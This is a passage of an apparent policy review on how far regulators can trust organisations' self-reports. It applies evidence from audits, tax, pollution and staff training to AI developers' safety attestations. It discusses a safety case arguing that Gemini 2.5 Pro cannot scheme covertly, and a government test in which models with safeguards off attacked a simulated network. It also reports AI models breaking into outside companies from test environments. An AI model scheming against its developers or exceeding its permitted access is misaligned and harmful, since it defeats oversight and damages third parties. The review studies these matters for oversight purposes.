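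The smaller companies seem at first to contradict this. According to the research firm Audit Analytics, roughly 40 percent of companies where only the managers assess controls have declared them ineffective in recent years, compared with around one in twenty of those with an auditor's opinion. Thousands of managers have told investors, with no auditor checking, that their controls don't work. Many of their companies are tiny, and a firm with three people in its finance department cannot easily separate the person who makes a payment from the person who approves it. Investors already expect such weaknesses, so the managers lose little by admitting them.

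That candour has limits. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But they also estimated that earnings were $719 million lower at companies that didn't fix weak controls, and that $935 million in falls in market value were delayed because companies hadn't disclosed their weaknesses. These estimates are rough because they depend on a statistical prediction of which companies had hidden problems.

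Outside auditors' testing did not catch everything either. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had corrected their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness before they corrected the figures, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to acknowledge a weakness. This fits the idea that managers stay quiet when admitting a problem would be expensive, but the auditors had also missed or accepted the same weaknesses.

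### Danish taxpayers and income that someone else reports

Danish researchers used a randomised experiment to test the accuracy of tax returns, which are self-reports with money at stake. The experiment covered individuals, including the self-employed, so it doesn't show how information moves inside a company. But it isolates better than any of the studies of organisations how people report when they know that someone else has reported the same fact.

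For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Employers and banks in Denmark report most people's wages and interest directly to the authority. The auditors found that taxpayers had under-reported about 0.3 percent of this kind of income, compared with around 40 percent of income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The overall rate of evasion was only about 2 percent because third parties report nearly all Danish income.

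Kleven and colleagues found that the type of income predicted evasion far better than taxpayers' social and economic characteristics did, which suggests that people with a lot of self-reported income are not simply less honest than others. Their second year of results supports this reading. They sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits raised self-reported income, but neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported, because there was hardly any evasion there to deter.

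The 40 percent figure suggests that the employers' reports explain more of the result than honesty does. Someone who looked only at the 2 percent could conclude that Danes are honest and that their word is enough. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it found that a developer's checkable statements were all accurate and then trusted the ones that nobody can check.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

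The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members reported on their own progress. At first the programme had no outside checks, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

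Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used a federal register of toxic emissions, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and measured whether a plant emitted more than expected for its size and type of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

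King and Lenox thought that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work. The comparison is not fully independent because the emissions in the register are companies' own estimates, although federal law requires companies to file them. It is also hard to know how members would have behaved if they had not joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to address this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9 percent relative to statistically similar plants.

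The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, which estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the local news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people and takes years to show. If that explains the difference, a company's unchecked promises may work reasonably well for dangers that mainly threaten the company itself. An AI developer has strong reasons of its own to prevent the theft of its models, but weaker ones to look for a rare misuse that would harm strangers. The trade association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

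### Companies that disclosed their own violations

The best evidence in favour of self-reporting concerns American companies that told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about violations the agency had not yet discovered. Since 1995 it has waived most or all of the punitive part of the fine for a company that reports a violation promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

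In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared facilities that voluntarily disclosed their own violations with similar ones that did not. The facilities that disclosed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less afterwards, and the improvement suggests that this leniency was justified. Voluntary disclosure was therefore a useful sign that a company was policing itself.

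This finding supports relying on companies, but the companies were admitting fault. Such admissions are more believable than claims of success, such as an attestation of adequate safety testing, because people rarely invent violations of their own. The admissions were also often minor. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the typical disclosed violation was a failure of reporting or record-keeping, and that the EPA's own inspectors tended to find more serious ones. Companies may have disclosed paperwork violations while withholding pollution violations, though paperwork violations are also the easiest for an internal review to find.

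Short and Toffel's other studies show how much the policy depended on ordinary enforcement. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or other enforcement action. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they studied which facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so under heavy regulatory surveillance, and less likely if they had poor compliance records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings suggest that regulators do best when they monitor facilities closely but don't use threats to obtain the promise.

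### When an organisation's own report can be trusted

An independent record helps only if the organisation expects someone to consult it. The Danish tax authority routinely compares employees' figures with their employers' reports. Taxpayers know this, and employees reported almost everything. American nursing homes left out about four falls in ten, even though the government held hospital claims for nearly all the missing falls. The American agency published the homes' figures without comparing them with those claims.

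Whether organisations admit problems also depends on how much the admission harms them. Tiny companies admit weak controls because investors already expect them at companies that size, and polluters report their own violations when the EPA reduces the fine in return. A nursing home that reports every fall loses families to a competitor that doesn't. Higher penalties for false reports may help, as long as reporting bad news honestly still does an organisation little harm.

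These comparisons also give a reason to be more sceptical of promises from organisations that perform poorly. Facilities with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments, and dirtier chemical companies were the most likely to join Responsible Care. A regulator who offered lighter supervision to any AI developer that signed a safety pledge could similarly attract the weaker developers.

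Some statements by AI developers can be checked against information held by others, as Danish wages can. If a developer trains a model in rented data centres, the cloud company has its own record of how much computing the developer used, and a regulator with the power to request that record could compare it with the developer's statement. Outside evaluators know whether they tested a model and for how long, and customers know about some of the failures that a developer should have reported. A statement that the testing was good enough is closer to Danish self-employment income, because no outside party routinely keeps a second record of it, so someone has to repeat the work to check it.

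## What outside checks of AI developers' safety claims have found

No study has yet measured AI developers' safety competence directly. Researchers have compared surgeons' and pilots' self-assessments with their performance, but nobody has published a similar test of AI developers' safety teams. Such a test could, for example, give several companies the same model with a known flaw and see which of them find it. Most existing checks compare companies' promises with their own documents. In a few cases, outsiders have examined the reasoning behind a safety claim or tested the model it concerned.

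### Scores for keeping public promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two of the researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator supported by enough evidence.

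The two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about half the points, so two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits its other figures.) Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

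A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept the others without publishing evidence, and that describing security measures in full could weaken them.

Some of the points were also easy to earn. Companies scored highest, averaging 92.2 percent, on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

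One of the 30 indicators, whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, comes fairly close to measuring competence. The scorers looked for documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

### Two indexes of company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, press reports, outside benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from risk assessment to governance. They used a fixed scale but chose how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators.

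The Future of Life Institute's assessment gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three leading companies shared the best grade for risk assessment, a C+. That grade may be the closest thing yet to an expert mark for safety competence, because the graders considered, among other things, how companies tried to draw out dangerous abilities in tests. But they graded descriptions of the tests, and the institute says that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

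The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts agreed. Expert raters can disagree widely, as they did about the orthopaedic residents.

Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the index penalises open models because businesses that download a model choose their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some merit for safeguards that customers can add or remove, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework of its own. Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel with a different outlook might have given higher grades, but it would probably have ranked the companies in a similar order.

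The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A company that withdraws a pledge before it applies can truthfully say it never broke it. A regulator who reads "we follow our safety framework" therefore needs to know which version the company means and what it removed from the previous version.

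The third exercise, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures only openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which had many rewritten indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

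| Scoring exercise | Evidence | Highest | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 16 companies, 30 indicators | Companies' own public documents | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Future of Life Institute: 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public documents, press reports, benchmarks, survey | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | About D+ |
| Wan and colleagues: 13 companies, 100 indicators | Companies' transparency reports and public information | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | About 41 |

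All three exercises measure disclosure more than competence. A company that documents mediocre tests thoroughly can outscore one with an excellent safety team and cautious lawyers. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search for the information. In the AI Safety Index, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Not answering may account for some of the drop, although the experts also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

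The results also depend heavily on the questions asked. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, but in 2025 it came second to last among the six companies that the transparency researchers have scored in every edition since 2023.

Developers that disclose more may still be somewhat more competent. A team that cannot explain what its test measures has probably not designed a good one, and publishing the method lets outsiders find mistakes. But nobody has checked how closely disclosure and competence are related, so a regulator who used a transparency score to measure competence would be guessing.

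These indexes are more useful for showing which claims an outsider could check. Most companies publish some safety test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out details others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

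### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

The argument's conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way. The second, based on the model's results on test tasks, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

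*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with methods from industries such as aviation and car-making. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from the published paper, DeepMind's public safety framework and the model card (a public summary of the model). DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers examined the argument and the reported evidence but did not rerun the tests.

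The reviewers first had difficulty working out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It left unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research group or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.

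The reviewers then tested the first premise. DeepMind had supported it partly by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed without anyone using stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing bad code.

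Both counterexamples are good, but CrowdStrike is the stronger one. Its update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, whereas Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The examples show that the general claim needed more support than DeepMind gave it. They don't show that DeepMind's oversight is weak, because both were accidents at other companies.

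On the second premise, the reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the test results gave "moderate" support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak" support to the more important claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. They did not put numbers on these judgements because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

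They also criticised DeepMind for relying on tests of the finished model. In other safety-critical industries, a manufacturer must also show that it looked for hazards systematically and that its organisation can act on what it finds. DeepMind may have had such evidence internally, but the published case did not include it.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers several things that DeepMind's paper lacked:

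- a statement of which decision the safety case is meant to support
- definitions of the harm, the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the hazard analysis behind the argument
- how long the case remains valid, and what later observation would invalidate it
- the developer's own view of which parts are weakest

If some evidence has to stay secret, they want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

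The test was deliberately severe. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' tendency to confirm their own views. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision to a document that may have been only a research paper. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, and they thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

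That last point is the most worrying for a regulator. DeepMind was unusually open and had already listed several weaknesses in its own argument, yet outsiders still found important terms undefined and a central premise poorly supported. A letter that says only "our safety testing is adequate" would give them no stated premises to examine. Developers can also avoid this sort of criticism by publishing nothing. Barrett and colleagues worried that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from publishing, so they tried to keep it constructive.

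### A government test that agreed with OpenAI

In the clearest recent case of agreement, a government institute's tests supported OpenAI's rating of its own models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

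OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and by the release on 3 September it had decided that the model reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to do so. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

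Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and set them to attack the network without human help. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

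The AI Security Institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Sol's failures also fit the lower rating OpenAI had given it, so the company and the institute ranked the older and newer models in the same order. This agreement is not complete proof, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test also covered only one simulated network, while the first of OpenAI's two conditions refers to "many" real systems, so the test bears more directly on the second condition.

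This case is less reassuring about developers' statements in general, for two reasons. First, OpenAI was admitting that its model was dangerous, which obliged it to strengthen its protections. Like a company's report of its own pollution violation, such an admission is easier to believe than a claim of safety, although a high rating also advertises the model's capability. Second, the institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so it checked OpenAI's judgement of the danger but not its claim to have contained it. A regulator deciding whether to object to a release needs to know about both.

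It is also easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A single clean success shows that the ability exists. Failures show much less, even if the test is a good one. If a model fails n independent attempts out of n, its true success rate could, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to about 26 percent for ten failures in ten attempts, and about 3 percent for a hundred failures in a hundred attempts. The formula accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that a better method would have drawn the ability out, which was one of the reviewers' main doubts about DeepMind's safety case. Outsiders can therefore more easily support a company's claim that a model is dangerous than a claim that it is not, but companies more often want regulators to accept the second claim.

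### Why so few results can be compared

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledges that replicating a safety test "often reveals subtle but important issues". Outside testers who follow a developer's written procedure may find that the developer carried it out wrongly, that a slight change in the wording of a prompt alters the result, or that the scoring method is biased. The forum's members have little reason to exaggerate the faults in their own tests, but it gives no examples and does not say how often each problem occurs, so its statement cannot be turned into an error rate.

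The forum also says that few organisations can do this work and that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Two testers can therefore reach different results only because they designed their tests differently. If a developer and an outside laboratory disagreed, a regulator could not assume that the developer was at fault.

The published cases are probably not typical either. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and products. When companies grant deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Unfavourable results may therefore be less likely to be published. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Barrett and colleagues describe this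 as the work closest to their own. Both reviews took place because Anthropic had written a risk report that an outsider could examine.

California's SB 53 has not yet filled this gap. Public arguments about it so far have mostly concerned documents, such as the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's safety reports, rather than whether a company's reported test results were right. The AI Safety Index panel noticed that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision. The panel could not tell, for example, which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

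Accidents sometimes reveal more than formal assessments do. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic found its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time.

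This is unusually direct evidence about one part of safety competence, the ability to notice that a test has gone wrong. That spring, Anthropic could have sincerely told a regulator that its test environments were secure. The incident also counts in the company's favour, because it searched its records voluntarily and published what it found.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is somewhat too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity independently, but it is more convincing for Anthropic. Both writers support a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to verify companies' safety work. This gives them a reason to make the argument, but it doesn't change the sequence of events.

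### How software developers misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial of a different skill offers better evidence on self-judgement, because the researchers could compare people's beliefs with a measured result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

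The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but the programmers' later estimate lies well outside that range.

The programmers had recorded how long each task took, so their overall impression contradicted their own records. This fits the pattern among pilots, who seemed to report simple facts about themselves more reliably than they judged their own ability. The programmers may have been mistaken because someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Safety testers often lack feedback for a similar reason.

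The trial has only limited bearing on safety attestations. It measured the average error of a small group judging a tool's effect, so it doesn't show whether the better programmers judged themselves more accurately. The programmers also weren't doing safety work, and they had no regulator to satisfy or product to launch. The trial does add to the studies of doctors and pilots by showing that skilled software professionals could be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size, even on projects they knew thoroughly.

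The slowdown was found with AI tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second study, which began in August 2025. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. A programmer who said in both years that AI made her about 20 percent faster may therefore have been wrong the first time and roughly right the second, even though her judgment had not improved.

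## Judging claims about staff AI literacy and training

Developers also vouch for their staff by saying that they have trained them. European regulators can expect many such statements because Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has, since February 2025, required companies that provide AI systems or use them at work to address their employees' AI literacy. The duty covers every kind of AI system, so it applies to a frontier developer as well as a hotel that uses a chatbot to answer guests.

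The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. Safety competence requires much more. An employee may know that chatbots invent facts but not know how to test whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

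The original Article 4 required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, but it did not define "sufficient". Companies had to consider what their staff already knew, where they would use the systems, and whom the systems would affect.

In 2025, the European Commission said in its *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers* that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* lists the minimum content of a programme, which includes a general understanding of AI and the risks of the particular systems the company provides or uses. Companies should document what they do, but they don't need outside certification, as National Law Review notes.

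The new text, in force since 27 July 2026, requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's marked-up version shows a new sentence under which companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) still describes the duty as supporting a "sufficient level" of literacy, so a regulator who relied on that summary would look for a threshold that is no longer in the Act.

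National regulators probably never enforced the stricter version. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission’s AI Literacy Q&As*, the Commission had said they would start enforcement on 3 August 2026, although private lawsuits were possible earlier. The softer text took effect a week before that date.

The change is defensible because no employer can guarantee what each employee has learned, and a company required to do so would be tempted to set a test that nobody could fail. The amended duty also gives a regulator something definite to check.

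A company can now truthfully attest that it has taken measures suited to its staff and systems to support AI literacy, even if few employees learned anything. The older claim, that staff had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy, was about what they knew, but it was too vague to test. Neither claim shows that a particular employee would notice a wrong answer from an AI system.

### Self-ratings compared with tests of AI literacy

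A company that wants to say more could ask its staff how much they know. In a study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *How to Assess AI Literacy*, 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan rated themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and answered 25 multiple-choice questions, most of them set in a classroom. One question was which task suits a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its answers more varied.

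The researchers dropped items that worked badly and compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of test score. The 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, all below the average of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found across many kinds of ability. Matching the subject of the self-rating to that of the test did not raise the correlations much. For example, teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI correlated at 0.10 with their scores on judging what AI can do.

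Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers statistically into six profiles:

| Self-rating | Test score | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 43 |
| Low | About average | 59 |
| Fairly high | Fairly high | 40 |
| Average | Fairly high | 47 |
| Near average (two profiles) | Near average | 99 |

A school that sent only its least confident teachers on a course would therefore train many who had average knowledge and miss the 43 who most overrated themselves. But "high" and "low" are relative to the other teachers in the study, so the profiles cannot show whether teachers as a group overrate themselves.

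Training did not eliminate overestimation. Among the 186 teachers who had learned about AI literacy, 75 belonged to a profile that mildly overrated itself. The researchers report no overestimating profile among the 102 without such training, although 33 scored slightly below their self-ratings and another 30 knew little and rated themselves accordingly. A course may raise confidence faster than knowledge, but this survey can't establish that, because the researchers questioned the teachers only once and confident people may be more likely to take courses.

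A low correlation between a questionnaire and a quiz matters little if the quiz doesn't measure anything useful. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) checked whether scores on a 20-question test of generative AI literacy predicted how well people did a task with a chatbot's help. In the study, 83 students with healthcare backgrounds took the test and completed a self-rating scale, then used a chatbot to help them interpret charts of nurses' teamwork. After the researchers adjusted for the students' chart-reading skill and their results without the chatbot, a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with a task score 0.22 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figure for the self-rating was −0.16, which was not statistically significant.

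The test therefore predicted performance better than the self-rating did, but not very well on its own, and with 83 students the result was only just significant (p = 0.04). It is also most precise for people with below-average literacy. A company could use it to find office staff who need help, but most safety engineers would presumably score near the top, so it could not separate the good ones from the rest.

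Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, gave 11 of the same questions to 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville. The correlation between self-rating and score was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The short test's reliability was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect, which would weaken any correlation, but the standard correction for this raises 0.07 only to about 0.10.

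Students with more experience of AI tools rated themselves higher than the others (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but answered slightly fewer questions correctly (55 percent against 60). Das and colleagues also note that the average self-rating (0.64) was higher than the average score (0.58). That comparison is weak evidence of bias, because a student who agrees fairly strongly with "I can skillfully use" AI tools is not predicting a quiz score of 64 percent.

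Frequent use of AI is also a poor substitute for a test. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, tested 6,746 new students at two universities, who averaged 59 percent. How often students used AI for academic work had almost no relation to their scores (r = −0.04). The 61 who said they always relied on it averaged about 7 out of 20, but some of them may have clicked carelessly through the test, which was unsupervised and did not count towards their grades. A company's report that its engineers use AI every day is very weak evidence of what they understand.

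### How ChatGPT users judged their own results

Staff increasingly work with AI, so they also have to judge results that are only partly their own. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per problem. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5.

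A second study, with 452 people, offered a small bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI.

| Second study | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overrated themselves by almost the same amount. ChatGPT improved people's results without improving their self-assessment, but the second study gives no reason to think it made their overestimation worse. ChatGPT users' self-estimates were still somewhat informative, correlating with actual scores at 0.32 in the first study and 0.34 in the second.

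People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second), and their actual scores were no higher. This finding about AI literacy has attracted attention because it seems to be the opposite of what a training programme is meant to achieve. The link between overestimation and people's reported ability to apply AI in practice was weaker and not significant in either study.

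These correlations are small, and Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with a self-rating questionnaire rather than a test. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overestimate their scores on a logic test, and that habit alone could produce the result. So although the studies show that a high self-rating of technical knowledge is a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of their own results, they do not show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves.

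Nobody has repeated the experiment with safety teams, so a regulator should not apply its four-point overestimate to them. The participants were members of the public recruited online, the literacy questionnaire was designed for non-experts, and the model was GPT-4o from May 2024. An engineer who has spent years looking for faults in AI models may trust their answers less than the participants did. But engineers who use a model to draft safety tests or read logs often have no answer key, whereas every logic problem in the experiment had one right answer.

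Researchers disagree about how much training helps. Finney and colleagues describe two studies in Hong Kong in which students' scores on an AI knowledge test rose from about 45 to about 61 percent after a seven-hour course. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 paper in which a short course did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations, so it is apparently easier to teach people that a chatbot can be wrong than to teach them to spot its errors.

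### Annual fitness certificates in UK finance

British financial firms have to judge the people they train as well as the training. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Under it, regulators approve the most senior managers, and firms assess a larger group of staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, such as mortgage advisers and people who oversee trading algorithms.

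The firm must certify each of these employees as fit and proper before they start the job, and reassess them every year. It considers their honesty, reputation, competence, and financial soundness. An employee the firm cannot certify has to stop doing that job. One senior manager is personally responsible for making sure the firm runs the process properly.

As evidence for these decisions, firms collect references from a new recruit's employers over the previous six years, and these references must disclose relevant misconduct findings. Firms also keep records of qualifications, training and appraisals, and many review customer files and complaints. Retail investment advisers must pass approved exams and complete 35 hours of professional development a year.

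The certificate is still self-attestation, because the employer issues it. But it names one person, covers one job and expires after a year, so it is far more specific than a statement that all staff have had training. A firm that certifies an adviser despite many complaints on file also creates evidence that could be used against it.

In a 2019 review of banks, the Financial Conduct Authority found that most had made a serious effort, but many could not show that their assessments worked or that they applied them consistently. The Prudential Regulation Authority reported in 2020 that about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought the wider regime had improved behaviour, but those firms were judging themselves. Neither review tested certified staff to check whether their certificates were right.

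Annual certification is also expensive, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the duty from legislation so that regulators could replace it with something lighter. An AI regulator could limit the cost by requiring certificates only for the few people who design dangerous-capability tests or approve their results. However, a developer would have less evidence to support its certificates than a bank does, because safety testers don't have customers who can complain about their work.

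### Inspecting a firm of 200 that says it has trained everyone

Suppose an AI developer with 200 employees, 12 of them safety testers, attests that all staff have completed its AI safety training. An inspector could ask for the following, starting with the cheapest:

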